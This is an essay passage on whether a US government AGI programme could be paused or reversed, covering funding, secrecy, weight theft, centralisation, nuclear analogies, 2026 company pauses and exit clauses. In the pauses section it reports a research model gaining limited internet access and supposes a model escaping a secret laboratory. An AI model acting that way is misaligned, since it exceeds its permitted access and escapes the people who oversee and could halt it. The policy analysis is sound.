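The Genesis Mission is not a crash programme for AGI. Its 297 projects include a simulation of a fusion device and a system for managing geothermal reservoirs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which again uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI. Genesis is also much smaller than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, with pledges totalling about $7.5 billion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*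 (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that those programmes each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today, though that is closer to their spending in peak years than to their average.

A later government could build something larger on top of Genesis. Its platform is meant to support large-scale training, and the mission already connects the national laboratories with the leading AI companies.

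### Money, people and secrecy

Congress approves most federal research spending a year at a time, so funding is the easiest part of a programme to withdraw. The multi-year contracts that the commission wanted would make it harder to withdraw, because a government that cancels one usually has to compensate the supplier.

A programme also gains defenders as more organisations take part. About 15 agencies and 70 outside organisations have joined Genesis. Gil calls it a decade-long effort and wants Congress to make it "their own". If he succeeds, Genesis will be harder to close. The space station survived the 1993 vote partly because it had contractors in many states.

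An opinion article in the South China Morning Post criticises Genesis for making the American government a tenant of technology companies, when in the 1940s it was an owner. Renting makes it easier for the government to withdraw, but the companies could go on training the same models for other customers.

The staff of an AGI project could return to private companies if those companies still existed. Aschenbrenner expected the government to vet the researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Officials could lift these restrictions in a day, but they might hesitate because the researchers would still know how to build the system.

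Publishing a secret late doesn't undo the decisions that secrecy protected from outside scrutiny. If outside scientists learn in 2035 that a safety test in 2029 was badly designed, they can no longer stop the training run that relied on it. Secrecy is therefore a less cautious choice than it can seem, even though officials can always publish a secret later and can't make a published method secret again.

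### Data centres, models and methods

Data centres are easier to convert than bomb factories. The plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington state, had little civilian use, and the government is still cleaning up the site. A hospital chain or a film studio could rent an AI data centre within months of a programme's end. That makes stopping cheaper but less convincing to a rival, because the government could take the machines back just as quickly.

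Deleting a model is technically simple, but proving that nobody kept a copy is difficult. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. When South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, inspectors could compare its enriched uranium with years of production records, but no similar method could show how many times someone had copied a file.

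Deletion also delays a programme for less time as methods improve. If the cost of matching a given model falls by two-thirds a year, a model that cost $9 billion to train could be rebuilt three years later for about $330 million. And deletion works only if the owner knows where every copy of the model is. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a government can't assume that an advanced model will stay inside the computers it was trained on.

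Methods are the hardest part of a programme to take back. Chessen and Martell describe the worldwide spread of modern AI techniques since 2017 as already irreversible, and conclude that trying to lock up AGI knowledge would probably fail and slow American progress. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson, warning in a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the failure to protect them would soon be irreversible. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

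Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in mid-2026, and it's hard to tell whether he was right. Chinese models are roughly half a year behind American ones, but theft, published papers and good Chinese research could each explain that. The two views also concern different kinds of knowledge. The basic techniques are public and will stay that way, but only a few dozen people may know a laboratory's newest training method. A government could still protect the newest methods, though probably only for months or a few years.

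Some knowledge fades without anyone trying to destroy it, because engineers forget, retire or move to other work, as they did after Apollo. This loss would slow a country that wanted to restart an AI programme, but perhaps not by much if AI systems had learned to do the engineers' work.

### Armies, economies and rivals

Dependence on a programme could outlast the programme. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force, in a memo that Singh (2026) discusses in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. The memo requires systems in which the Pentagon can replace components as fast as companies bring out new ones. That would make it easier to drop a supplier or a faulty model, but not to do without AI altogether, which would mean retraining officers in work they no longer did themselves.

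The historian Adam Tooze points out that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash (Tooze, *Against historic normalization*, 2026). He thinks today's AI boom is different because it depends on private fortunes, risky debt and complicated finance. A government that stopped AI development could therefore anger investors and pension savers as well as contractors.

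The direct loss might be smaller than this suggests. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. Those figures don't cover a panic in which banks and funds that had lent to AI companies failed together. But they suggest a gradual halt would be affordable and that Tooze's point applies mainly to a sudden one.

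The rival's response may be the hardest part to reverse, and it could begin before the programme had built anything. Chessen and Martell worry that an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would start a militarised race with China, which the United States might lose because China is so good at building infrastructure. They put China's yearly growth in power generation at five times America's. Suppose Beijing responded with its own AGI project. Even if Congress cancelled the American project a year later, the Chinese one would by then have its own staff, budget and defenders. China has similarly kept trying to make its own chips after Washington offered to sell it better ones.

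### One Western project or several?

The main argument for combining Western AI development in one project is that several companies will race each other even if they all want to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams meant a lower risk of disaster. One project would also have fewer buildings and people to protect from spies. It would be easier to stop too, since one order could halt the work, whereas stopping it at half a dozen companies would require them all to agree.

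On the other hand, a single project would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and would leave fewer people outside who understood the technology well enough to object. It would also be a more valuable target for spies, since one spy inside it could learn everything rather than just one laboratory's share. Pooling chips might speed up the work, but government procedures might slow it down, which people worried about safety might welcome.

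People who favour waiting argue that it keeps more options open. Washington could leave the companies separate in 2027 and still merge them in 2028, but a merged project would be hard to split. By then the teams would have moved, the companies would have lost their customers, and the government would have classified the knowledge that new competitors would need.

Governments have reversed such mergers, though. President Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917 to help with the war. Three months later, Congress required him to return them in good condition within 21 months of a peace treaty, and to pay the owners in the meantime. After the war, the official in charge asked for another five years and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, but the companies got their lines back in March 1920. Breaking up the telephone company AT&T, a mature monopoly with no such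 deadline, took much longer. The US government sued it in 1974, and it split up in 1984.

A railway line is still there after two years of government control, but an AI company whose research had been secret for two years might have nothing current to sell. Centralising therefore probably closes off more options than waiting, at least without a law as specific as the one for the railways.

But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a spy copies the most advanced model while Congress debates, no later merger will get it back. This is the best argument against treating waiting as the safe choice, but it doesn't show that a merger is needed. The government could impose strict security rules on separate companies and send its own experts to help them. If that stopped most theft, it would remove much of the urgency without giving one organisation control. Aschenbrenner's case would be much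 stronger if only a single guarded site could stop China's intelligence services. Nobody has shown publicly whether separate companies could be made secure enough.

### Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner predicted that governments would inevitably take on the project. He compared it with early 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project also started slowly, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for an initial $6,000 in research funding. Aschenbrenner expected the same sudden change once scientists agreed that superintelligence was close and AI had demonstrated a frightening ability, such as hacking critical systems.

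There were frightening demonstrations in 2026, but the American response so far has been much milder than he expected. The US government banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, set up voluntary testing and signed a voluntary accord with six companies. His forecast runs to 2028, so he may still be right. He also defined the project loosely enough that a large set of defence contracts might qualify as one.

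The 2026 ban suggests why a merger may never happen. Officials who can use existing law to take a model off the market already have a good deal of control over the companies and don't need to own them. Governments have treated most militarily important technologies this way. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but no country needed a Manhattan Project for any of them. The Pentagon buys them on the open market and keeps only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber.

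Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. If an army has to add secret data, special tools and trained staff, the model can stay in private hands. But if anyone who has the model can tell it to break into a power grid, it's closer to a finished bomb. In 2024 models needed a lot of added software to do useful work on their own. The break-ins of 2026 show that they no longer need as much for hacking, so the comparison with electricity is now weaker in that area.

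Aschenbrenner used the claim that a government project is inevitable to argue for starting one early. If that claim is right, starting two years sooner just gives everyone more time to prepare. But if the project is avoidable, starting sooner could bring about one that would otherwise never have existed.

### How well does the nuclear comparison fit?

Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds them useful on one point, the danger of giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, just as the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that others might use to hurt millions of people. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole power to order a launch, and some members of Congress want to limit it.

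She thinks the comparison fails because the two cause harm differently. A nuclear launch kills people directly within the hour. An AI model can be released to the public, as nuclear weapons never have been, and it does its damage later, when some of its many users misuse it.

Her argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who held up government control of nuclear weapons as the model for a sane chain of command. If Americans are uneasy about one person controlling the bomb, they have reason to feel the same about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would answer that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained presidents, while the boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves failed their first test. That is a fair point about companies, but it is less reassuring about a secret project, because courts and voters might not know there was anything to restrain.

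The science is also different. Physicists had worked out most of what they needed to know about fission before the Manhattan Project began, and they could tell whether a bomb worked by detonating it. AI researchers have no settled theory of intelligence and no agreed test for whether they have succeeded, so an AGI project would have no natural stopping point. Tooze adds that people tend to choose historical comparisons with comforting endings. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and they remember that the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race without a nuclear war.

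The nuclear record is still useful evidence of how people in a government AI programme would behave. Officials who have spent billions in secret will want something to show for it, whether they're building bombs or models, and their staff will want to see whether what they built works. But the record is a poor guide to what can be physically undone. Bomb-grade uranium is hard to make and inspectors can measure it, so nuclear disarmament is easier to check than AI disarmament would be.

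### What happened when AI companies paused

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped or delayed important work. OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in his second essay on pacing. Axios reported a pause in August, and Reuters reported a shelved release.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
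| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

A developer in a close race can pause. OpenAI halted its most advanced training after a research model gained limited access to the internet, even though its competitors carried on. The company now has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

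But the companies all meant these interruptions to be temporary, and none lasted long enough to use up much of America's lead over China. Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the company's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The pauses are also uncertain evidence about a state programme. A president could order a pause as quickly as a chief executive, without worrying about losing customers to a competitor. But companies have reasons for caution that a defence project lacks. They can face lawsuits if a model causes damage, and they need the public to trust their products. OpenAI and Anthropic also explained their pauses publicly, so outsiders could complain that they were too short. If a model escaped from a secret government laboratory, the people deciding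 whether to pause might be the only ones who knew about the escape.

Ending a programme for good is a different decision from pausing it. No leading AI company has closed its frontier research, and the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of whether a government could close its own.

### Voters and investors

People outside the companies can also slow construction. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried more about electricity bills, water and pollution than about superintelligence.

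The votes show that local opposition can beat well-funded companies, but mostly before the companies have built anything. Local votes would do less to stop a federal programme, because Washington can build on its own land, where local planning rules have much less force. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres. A government that called the project vital to national security could probably go further.

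Technology shares fell in the same week. The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

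A fall in share prices makes new data centres more expensive to finance, but existing ones can keep running. It would affect a state programme mainly through its suppliers. It could also expand the state's role. If a big AI developer ran out of money, officials who believed the country was in a race with China might rescue it, and the government would own part of an AI company without having planned to start a programme.

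### Building in an exit

A programme is easiest to make reversible before it starts. *On optimism about new military technologies* argues that American military planners have often expected too much of new technology, and recommends independent reviews and phased investment.

A made-up example shows what an exit is worth. Suppose an AI programme costs $100 billion and has a 40 percent chance of producing something worth $200 billion. A government that commits all the money at once can expect to lose $20 billion:

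0.4 × 200 − 100 = −20

Now suppose it can spend $20 billion first, find out whether the programme will work, and spend the other $80 billion only if it will. It can then expect to gain $28 billion:

0.4 × (200 − 80) − 20 = 28

The whole improvement comes from the 60 percent of cases in which the government stops early. If the reviewers always recommend carrying on, the expected result is again a loss of $20 billion. The reviewers therefore need to be people whose careers don't depend on the programme.

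The Genesis order doesn't provide for this kind of review. The energy secretary, who runs the mission, must report to the president every year on its progress, its partnerships and any new powers it needs. The report doesn't have to address whether the mission should end, and the order has no expiry date.

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to continue a programme, but they can easily renew it. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act, the law behind the military's priority ratings, more than 50 times since 1950. Expiry dates seem to work better when outsiders know what legislators are voting on. From 2006 the National Security Agency used a section of the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Congress extended the section's expiry date in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know about the collection. Edward Snowden, a contractor,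 revealed it in 2013. An independent oversight board then found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

For an AI programme, similar rules might include a public end date, a review board with full access to the models, and a list of test results, agreed in advance, that would halt training. The government could rent computing power instead of building its own, borrow staff from companies as Japan did in the 1980s, and keep at least two competing suppliers. Aschenbrenner himself wanted the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials.

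One drawback of these rules is that reviews take time, which matters more in a close race. Another is that a rival may be less impressed by a programme that its owner can easily cancel, so someone who wants the programme to deter China might object to an exit. The railway law of 1918 avoided part of this problem by tying the end of government control to a peace treaty instead of a fixed date. An AI programme could have a similar clause ending it once the rival had accepted inspections, but the two governments would first have to agree on what the inspectors should look for.
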